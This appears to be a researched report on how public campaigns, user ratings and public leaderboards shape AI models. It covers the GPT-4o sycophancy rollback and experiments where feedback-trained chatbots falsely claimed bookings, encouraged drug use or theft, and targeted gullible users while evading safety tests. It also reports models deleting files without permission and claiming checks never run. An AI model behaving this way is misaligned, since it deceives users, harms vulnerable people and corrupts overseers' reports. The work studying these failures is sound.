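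After briefing lawmakers, ControlAI counts their public declarations that mention extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. It recorded 21 in Britain, along with two debates in the House of Lords. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months, and ControlAI staff testified at several parliamentary hearings on AI risk.

These numbers are good evidence that briefings can get lawmakers to sign and speak, although some of the lawmakers who made the 21 declarations after a briefing may have been planning to speak anyway. The numbers are much weaker evidence of influence on policy, and Britain still has no such binding law.

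### Why timing does not show cause

President Trump's public position on AI risk appeared to soften in autumn 2026, though campaigns may not have caused the change. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

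The change came after months of advertising, briefings and protests, but also after reports that AI models had broken into real companies' computers, the release of more capable models, and a run of worrying polls before the November elections. Labow's poll, taken in late September, found that only 31% of Americans approved of the president's handling of AI. Any of these could have changed his position, as could private advice from people the public will never be able to identify. There is no comparison case to show what he would have said without the campaigns.

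The causes may also have worked together. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab argues that dramatic events mostly amplify movements that already exist. If so, a hacking incident and a campaign might each have drawn little lasting attention without the other, and there would be no sensible way to say how much of the change each caused.

It is also unclear how far Trump's position moved. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In December six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement is a step towards the outside scrutiny campaigners want, but it rests on voluntary commitments that Trump and the companies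 had signed on 29 September, only 15 days after the "hoax" remark. Officials had probably begun negotiating those commitments before that remark, in which case his public remarks are a poor guide to when the policy changed.

According to Social Change Lab's article, anger about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom a facial recognition system had misidentified in Detroit, led activists to force cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019 and police arrested Williams in January 2020, so the arrest can't have caused that ban, though it may have helped campaigns elsewhere.

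FLI's advertising could provide a better test, because it began in only five states. Researchers could compare the change in opinion there with the change in similar states that had no advertising:

effect of the advertising = change in the five states − change in the comparison states

Suppose the share of voters who name AI as a top issue rises from 6% to 10% in the five states, and from 6% to 9% in the others. News and new models presumably affected both groups, so only one point of the four-point rise would be attributed to the advertising. With 1,000 people in each survey, the margin of error on that one point would be more than three points either way, so the researchers would need much larger samples. The method would work less well for measuring the effect on new laws, because several of the five states were already considering AI laws when FLI chose them and might have passed them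 without advertising.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Trippenbach and colleagues credit the film with moving public opinion, but no AI campaign has reached as many people at once.

Researchers knew the date in advance and could measure opinion on both sides of it. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans nationwide just before and just after the broadcast, and found almost no change in their views on nuclear policy. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who interviewed the same people before and after, also reported limited effects. The early results were surprising enough that two other researchers, French and Van Hoorn, called their 1986 reassessment *Half a Nation Saw Nuclear War and Nobody Blinked?*

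One likely reason is that the public already agreed. Large majorities had supported a freeze on nuclear weapons before the film, and the House of Representatives had passed a resolution for one in May 1983. Support for AI safety rules is similarly broad, so a film about AI might make the issue matter more to people without changing their views on policy. Polls that asked only about policy before and after the film would miss that effect.

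The film's most important viewer may have been President Reagan, who saw it in October, more than a month before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In January 1984 he noticeably softened his tone towards the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles. But in September 1983 the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, and in November a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet leaders, who feared that it might be cover for a real attack. Historians still disagree about how much each event affected him, but if the film did influence policy, it did so through Reagan's own reaction rather than through public opinion.

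## Thumbs up, thumbs down: how user ratings change a model

Most chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer. Clicking one is the easiest way for the public to influence a model. Developers use the clicks to find faults, choose between versions of a model and train the next one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users, a fault that ratings had probably helped cause.

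### From a click to a reward signal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together, and gives the answer a thumbs down. The developer first stores the rating along with the conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire rated conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five years, separates them from the user's ID before using them, and may use them for research or training. A user who objects to one sentence about a dose may therefore be sharing all the medical history she typed earlier in the conversation. Neither company commits to using the data, and neither page gives users a way to find out what happened to their rating.

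Few users rate a model's responses. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 programmers at Google who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks and rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that only about 0.1% of Meta's chatbot messages received a Love reaction (a heart).

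Developers can get more data by inferring a rating from what the user types next. Nam and colleagues used a language model to label the mood of each follow-up message. It found satisfaction or frustration in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases the researchers checked. But a mood, like a thumb, reflects what the user thought of the answer. She may be annoyed by a correct answer she doesn't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

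**Filtering.** Raw feedback includes jokes, slips and deliberate attempts to make a model worse. Correct refusals are a particular problem, because people who ask for dangerous instructions will probably dislike being turned down. *WildReward* (2026) describes a dataset of about 186,000 examples in which users' reactions serve as the ratings. A second model checked the complaints and corrected about 572 that objected to a valid refusal. Han and colleagues tried a similar filter but saw little improvement. They left most such ratings in the data and relied on a separate safety score to counteract them. The OpenAI and Anthropic pages don't describe how the companies filter ratings.

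The live trials before a full release are called A/B tests. Companies randomly give users either the new version or the old one, so the test is a fair way to find out which one people like more. OpenAI hasn't published figures from the tests of its April 2025 update, so outsiders can't tell how much better the new version did.

**Training.** Meta has given the most detailed public account of how a click becomes a reward signal. Han and colleagues did it in four steps:

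1. They collected a million chatbot responses, including 100,000 with a Love reaction. Loved responses made up 10% of the data instead of the natural 0.1%, which gave the computer enough of them to learn from.
2. They trained a small language model to read a conversation and estimate the probability that the latest response would receive a Love reaction.
3. They checked these predictions against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions in live tests.
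4. They then trained a much larger chatbot to write responses that scored well with this predictor, as well as with two other models that judged helpfulness and safety.

A click therefore also affects the scores of answers that no user will rate. OpenAI has disclosed that in April 2025 it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but not how it built the signal or how much weight the signal had.

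People also can't use a rating to comment on anything beyond the conversation. A nurse may think that a company should not offer a chatbot for medical advice at all, but her thumbs down shows the developer only that she disliked an answer. *Constraining Participation* (2024) criticises feedback buttons for this reason and calls for companies to discuss the purpose of their models with the groups that the models affect.

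### Who clicks, and on what

Users choose what to rate, so rated answers are not a fair sample of all answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 (10%) are bad. Users rate 1% of the good answers and 3% of the bad ones. The developer receives 90 ratings of good answers and 30 of bad ones:

share of bad answers among ratings = 30 ÷ (30 + 90) = 25%

A developer that treated the ratings as a fair sample would think the chatbot failed two and a half times as often as it did. If this bias stayed constant, the developer could still use the figure to track changes over time. But suppose an update makes the chatbot warmer without making it more accurate, and pleased users now rate 2% of the good answers. There are then 180 ratings of good answers and still 30 of bad ones, so bad answers' share of the ratings falls to 14%. The chatbot appears much improved, although it gives as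 many bad answers as before.

An A/B test doesn't solve this problem, because the new version can change who leaves a rating. The developer would have to grade a random sample of all conversations, including those nobody rated.

Self-selection also affects which subjects the ratings cover. Han and colleagues found that Love reactions clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot, and that users often gave one to say goodbye. People who ask about tax would have little influence on a model trained on such data. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, that users may complain less about basic failures as models become more capable, which would make emotionally charged conversations a larger share of the ratings.

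### The GPT-4o update

By April 2025 OpenAI had made several major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. For the next update, engineers wanted to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as another reward signal.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested a handful on some users. The clear winner was a version staff called HH, because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

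The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, and staff opened a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's own written rules already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required before a new model's release measured it. HH did well on the standard tests and the A/B tests, and the company decided that the testers' impressions were not enough to stop the launch.

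The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, which is more dangerous than flattery. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

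OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, from 2 May, is more cautious. It gives an "early assessment" that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the shift worse. Memory also seemed to add to the problem in some cases. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings.

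OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, train models explicitly against sycophancy, and test for sycophancy before release. It would let problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. The company said it was also exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT should behave by default.

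The public exposed damage that its own ratings had probably helped cause. It could do both partly because ratings and complaints covered different things. A user who clicks a thumb judges one answer, and a little extra praise in one answer is pleasant. The complaints were about a pattern, which people could see once they compared examples. They also included comments and screenshots, so engineers could tell what had gone wrong. However, the complaints arrived only after the release, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

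OpenAI had gone back to its March version, although its head, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were both too sycophantic. The March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. In August GPT-5 replaced it and was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the charity Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users called it cold and felt they had lost a friend. By October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linking to a memo that aimed for 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

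### How a few changes can tip a model into flattery

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. A model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward signal and 0.2 on user ratings, and the flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. The main signal has a weight of 1, and the developer adds ratings with a weight of *w*:

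honest answer = 1.0 + 0.2*w*

flattering answer = 0.7 + 0.8*w*

The two totals are equal when *w* is 0.5. Training favours the honest answer when *w* is lower and the flattering answer when it is higher. At 0.4, the honest answer totals 1.08 and the flattering one 1.02. At 0.6, the flattering answer totals 1.18 and the honest one 1.12.

Now suppose one team adds ratings at the safe weight of 0.4, while another reduces the weight of the main signal from 1 to 0.7 for an unrelated reason. Without ratings, the second change is safe too, since the honest answer still scores higher (0.70 to 0.49). With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.81 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8) to the honest answer's 0.78 (0.7 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2). Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI's second explanation describes something like this, though the company gave no numbers.

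Training can also turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised form of training on human preferences, in which the developer has unlimited data and the training program finds the best possible solution. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all disagreeing answers another, the result follows a simple rule:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ β)

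Here β measures how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with a mistaken user half the time, and agreement earns 0.1 more reward than correction. If β is 0.1, training raises the odds of agreement by a factor of about 2.7, and the model agrees 73% of the time. If the developer lowers β to 0.05 and the raters' preference stays the same, the model agrees 88% of the time.

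Real training is less exact, so these percentages are only illustrative. But according to the paper's analysis, the bias comes from people's preferences rather than from mistakes in learning them. If that is right, collecting more ratings of the same kind won't remove it.

### Do people really prefer flattery?

Researchers have good evidence that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which answers that matched a user's views were more likely to be chosen. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more. Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts also made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair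 the relationship, so the answers they rated higher were worse for them.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of the same model. They instructed one to put accuracy first and two to be sycophantic to different degrees, and gave the fourth no special instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The accurate version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. Two hundred Americans then each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accurate version 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary version, and found it less respectful and less satisfying.

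The researchers measured accuracy in a separate test, so the participants never had to choose between a correct answer and a false one. The accurate version may also have received lower ratings because of its tone. If so, a developer could improve its ratings by making it more polite, without making it less accurate. The most sycophantic version scored no better than the ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable.

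People seem to like flattery only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated answers ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Trust rose as answers went from critical to neutral or supportive, then fell when they became flattering. Users may therefore object to flattery once it is obvious, as they did with GPT-4o. Ratings protect less well against mild agreement that a user mistakes for good judgement.

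Ratings of real conversations are consistent with this. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, ran an automated classifier on more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 to flag those in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs or values, or leading them to act against their values. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

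The classifier also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who regretted sending a message Claude wrote for them gave fewer thumbs up than average, while users who had adopted a false belief gave more. Unlike someone who regrets a message, someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks the conversation went well.

These comparisons don't show that the distortion caused the better ratings. Users chose whether to rate, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers are better, on 360 invented prompts. Selecting the answers it scored highest did little to change how often harmful answers appeared. So a bias in user ratings doesn't necessarily carry over into every reward signal, but this preference model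 would not have corrected it.

### Experiments on training from user feedback

The best-known warning about training on user ratings comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. After each round, a program selected the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and trained the chatbot to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst. Before these rounds, the chatbot had ordinary safety training and rarely did anything harmful.

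In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings if the chatbot told them about it. The chatbot learned to say it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and gave better ratings if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage them.

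Users of a therapy chatbot probably would not all reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it and the other 98% preferring sensible advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from background information in the prompt and gave harmful advice only to them. The two groups differed in traits such as gullibility, but the result held even when the prompt did not describe them in those words. A tester who picked 100 of these users at random would expect to find only two who received harmful advice.

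The obvious safeguards only partly worked. When the researchers mixed in standard safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot remained harmful but did better on published safety tests. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the second model to detect.

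The experiment's main weakness is that no real users took part. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, so the results show how training on such ratings changes a model, not how often people give them. Han and colleagues provided part of the missing evidence in 2025, when they randomly assigned real Meta AI users to one of three versions of the chatbot. All three had weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight on Love reactions.

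| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Training two versions of the chatbot on users' heart reactions increased those reactions by 9.7% and 28%, and made the chatbot more cheerful. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot also learned to say goodbye. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, which brought in hearts without improving its answers. Safety scores also fell somewhat in both versions.

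This is much milder than what happened in the simulations, but it doesn't rule out the targeted harm that Williams and colleagues found. Meta used a separate safety signal throughout, and its researchers looked for changes by reading examples, which could easily miss behaviour towards a small group of users. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where vulnerable users are probably most common. The smaller increase, of 9.7%, is also uncertain. The researchers treated every message as independent, although one person can send many, and even on that assumption the true increase could have been below 1%.

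In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the simulated settings and trained 11 open models of different sizes. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful or one-sided answers. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited these users less (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), because they found safe ways of earning high ratings. But larger models exploited them more when users asked a general chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking (0.81), and when they asked political questions (0.72). The researchers traced the reversal to features such as whether the model had the role of a therapist and whether it had to infer from a user's writing what they wanted to hear.

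A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer to train on user feedback. Most of the standard safety tests that Eshuijs and colleagues examined did not predict which models would become harmful. The exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted exploitation well in the setting about harmful advice. All 11 models were small and are now old, and the users were again simulated, so the correlations are weak evidence of how large the risk is in today's products.

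### Using feedback without training a flatterer

User feedback has also made models better. In 2023 Jing Xu and colleagues at Meta released BlenderBot 3x, a chatbot trained on conversations and feedback from members of the public who had agreed to take part. They used methods to learn from helpful users while discounting those trying to provoke toxic answers. People preferred the new chatbot to its predecessor in conversation, and it gave safer responses in difficult situations, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the new conversations.

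*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) studies remarks that people make to a chatbot during ordinary conversation. It compares answers revised using these remarks with answers revised using the conversation alone, and an automated judge checks whether the revisions fix the user's complaint. The paper concludes that users contribute information that models can't find for themselves, which is a reason to collect comments as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

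The safest use of ratings may be to flag problems. OpenAI says a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and staff can read the conversation to find out what. Nam and colleagues recommend using users' moods the same way, to pick out conversations worth studying. Their mood labels were most reliable for frustration, matching human judgement in 85% of cases, compared with 69% for satisfaction. If staff investigate complaints but don't use them as a reward signal, training doesn't directly reward the model for pleasing the people who complain.

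A developer that does want to train on approval can keep it separate from accuracy. In the invented example, the flattering answer won because a high rating made up for a low score on the main signal. The developer could instead reject any answer that scores below 0.9 on the main signal and use ratings only to choose among the rest. The flattering answer, at 0.7, would then be rejected however much weight the ratings had. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for future work, with helpfulness as the condition. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes correcting the reward to remove the advantage of agreeing with the user, and proves that this correction is the best possible one under idealised assumptions. Both methods need a reliable way to recognise a good answer or an agreeable one without asking the user.

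OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction but didn't explain how it would measure it. The easiest measure is whether people come back, but a lonely person may return every day to a chatbot that is making their life worse. At Meta, a ten-percentage-point rise in a new user's rate of Love reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But users were also more likely to return to HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw.

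Asking users to rate an answer again after they have acted on it would be a better test. People who regretted sending messages Claude wrote gave low ratings, which suggests that later ratings would catch advice that turns out badly. Later ratings would be much less useful for catching answers that leave people with false beliefs, because people tend to keep rating those answers highly. The developer would still have to check the facts independently.

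## Public votes and public tests that compare models

On public voting sites, visitors compare answers from two models, and the site combines their votes into a ranking of models. The best-known site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026.

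### From a vote to a ranking

Visitors type a question, and the site picks two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side under the names Model A and Model B. Visitors can ask as many follow-up questions as they like before they pick the better answer, call it a tie or reject both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't affect it. Visitors can also compare models they choose by name, but Arena's *FAQ* says those votes don't count towards the ranking.

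A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for turning paired comparisons into scores. In rating points, its formula is:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

If A leads B by 60 points, the exponent is −60 ÷ 400, or −0.15. Ten to the power of −0.15 is about 0.708, and 1 ÷ (1 + 0.708) is about 0.585, so A should win about 58.5% of the votes between them, not counting ties. A computer searches for the scores that best fit all the votes.

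The scores let readers compare two models even if voters have never judged them against each other. If A leads B by 60 points and B leads C by 60, the formula predicts that A will win about 67% of votes against C. This works only if a single scale describes the models well, which it may not if one is better at poetry and another at tax questions.

Leads at the top are now much smaller than 60 points. In the first week of September 2026, the highest-ranked model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 1507 points, with a margin of error of 5, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). All of the top ten had at least 1492. A model with a 15-point lead wins about 52% of votes, so a visitor who compared the first and tenth models a few times would probably not notice which was better.

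The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model's score would change none of its predictions. A high score therefore can't show that a model is good enough for any particular use. Voters' expectations can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues from the site's repeated votes on unchanged models that people's standards have risen.

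### What voters reward

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 240,000 votes on Chatbot Arena and found that visitors agreed well with expert raters. This suggests that visitors weren't voting carelessly, but experts can share the public's weaknesses. In an experiment with deliberately flawed answers, evaluators penalised factual errors less than short answers or bad grammar.

Visitors also favour long and neatly formatted answers. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, introduced a correction for this in August 2024. It adds four differences between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation: their length and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The calculation then estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, separately from the strength of the model.

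Suppose a model always writes the longer answer and wins 58.5% of its votes, which gives it a 60-point lead. If the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 55% of the time, length accounts for about 35 of those points. The correction removes them, leaving a 25-point lead, equivalent to winning about 54% of votes.

The real correction moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B substantially. Length mattered far more than formatting. But Li and colleagues did not randomly vary the length of answers, so they could not fully separate style from quality. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better, in which case the correction removes some credit the model deserved.

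In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. A model can still gain votes by sounding more certain than it should, because visitors who don't know the answer have little else to judge by.

The votes contain very little information about safety. The person who asked the question casts the vote, so a correct refusal will probably lose votes, just as it attracts thumbs-down ratings. The people a dangerous answer might hurt don't get a vote.

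Rare failures barely affect a model's score, even when voters recognise them. Suppose a model usually wins half its votes but gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, and always loses that vote. Its share of wins falls from 50% to 49.95%, which lowers its score by about a third of a point. Claude Fable 5's score had a margin of error of 5 points after 27,000 votes, so a drop of that size would be too small to detect.

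Arena has begun to publish rankings that don't depend on votes. Since June 2026 its Agent Arena has randomly assigned models to people who want an AI agent to do a job, such as writing software or analysing finances. It then tracks, among other things, whether users approve the result or complain, and whether the agent tries to use tools that don't exist. On 8 October the company added an Alignment Index, which, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, measures failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a job.

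The index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena found that newer generations did better, but that even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run. A voter who believed such a claim might well have favoured the model that made it. For this index, the public supplies realistic tasks and the company decides which behaviour counts as a failure.

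### Who votes

Anyone can vote, but the visitors are not a representative sample of the people AI affects. The mix of voters can change which model ranks higher, even if the models and everyone's preferences stay the same. In an invented example, one group of voters prefers model A to model B 60% of the time, and another prefers it 40% of the time. If the first group casts 80% of the votes, A wins 56% of them and leads by about 42 Elo rating points. If the first group casts only 30%, A wins 46% and trails by about 28 points.

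The best evidence that real preferences vary in this way comes from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples chosen to match the populations of Britain and the United States. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They scored several unnamed models' answers to their opening message from 1 to 100. The researchers asked participants to make many of the conversations about values or controversial subjects, where they expected disagreement.

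Some models moved several places in PRISM's ranking when the researchers counted only the scores of participants from one region. Some of these regional groups were small, so chance explains part of the movement. PRISM's overall ranking also differed from Chatbot Arena's. The choice of topics matters too, because a model that is good at discussing abortion may not be good at fixing code. The participants were fluent English speakers with internet access, so PRISM probably understates how much preferences vary across the world.

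PRISM's main advantage over an open voting site is that it records who gave each score, so a developer can check whether a model that is popular overall does badly with older people or with people in a particular country. More votes from the same kinds of visitor would make Arena's scores more precise but would not reveal such differences.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A high ranking brings publicity and customers, so developers try to improve theirs. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that reached second place. Willison (2025) quotes the site's complaint that Meta should have made clear it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Later, the version that Meta released for download ranked far lower.

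Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's own practices favoured a few large companies. They examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the main site between January and March 2025, and Google had tested 10. Meta's total was 43 with the separate ranking for models that interpret images included. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. A company could see how each version scored and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the site.

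If a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model, the highest score will usually overstate how good that version is. The scores differ because different visitors ask different questions. The typical size of this error is called the standard deviation. Each score has about a 6.7% chance of being more than 1.5 standard deviations too high, and so a 93.3% chance of not being that far off. The chance that all ten avoid an error that large is 0.933 to the power of ten, or about 50%. The highest score therefore has about a 50% chance of being more than 1.5 standard deviations too high, and on average it is 1.54 standard deviations too high.

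With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so publishing only the best of ten scores adds about 17 points. That is more than the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. With 27,000 votes, the standard deviation falls to about 2 points and the advantage to about 3.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

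Ten versions of one model are usually similar, which reduces the advantage of picking the best one. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions may need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Outsiders can't choose the right correction, because the developer keeps the number of versions and their scores private.

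The companies also received data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while less than 30% had gone to 83 models with downloadable weights combined. To test whether the data helped, they trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the site's questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It did little to improve performance on other tasks, which suggests that the model had learned what the site's visitors like.

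### The site's reply and its later rules

Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It attributed the difference between the two identical models' scores to ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise.

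The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. For 50 equally good versions, the method used above gives about 14 points, so Arena's estimate is plausible if the gain comes only from luck. If the versions differ in quality, the gain can be larger, but then the developer has also found a version that voters prefer.

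Arena also pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that an AI model grades the answers, so the result from training on Arena's data may not apply to human votes.

Arena has since adopted some of the proposed reforms. The table compares the proposals with its current rules, which are set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's current policy |
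|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers receive the results of unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as the system has room |
| Remove the same share of proprietary and open models | No quota |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
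| Disclose which models the site has removed | A public list of retired models |

Since September 2025, when the site has tested a model anonymously before release, it has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. An earlier LMArena policy required 2,000 new votes when a developer had tested more than ten versions, but the current one gives no number. If a model has a lucky 17-point advantage after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes reduce it to about 6 points, though the developer may already have announced the higher score by then.

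Arena has also changed how it filters and adjusts votes. In July 2025 it strengthened a filter for conversations in which a visitor tries to find out which model is answering, since a fan or an employee could then vote for that model. In September it began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it began correcting for voters' tendency to prefer the answer on the left in one kind of comparison.

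Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. Constantin reports that Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026, eight months after it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. The company publishes its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of its work, but they can't see the private scores.

### Tests written by the public

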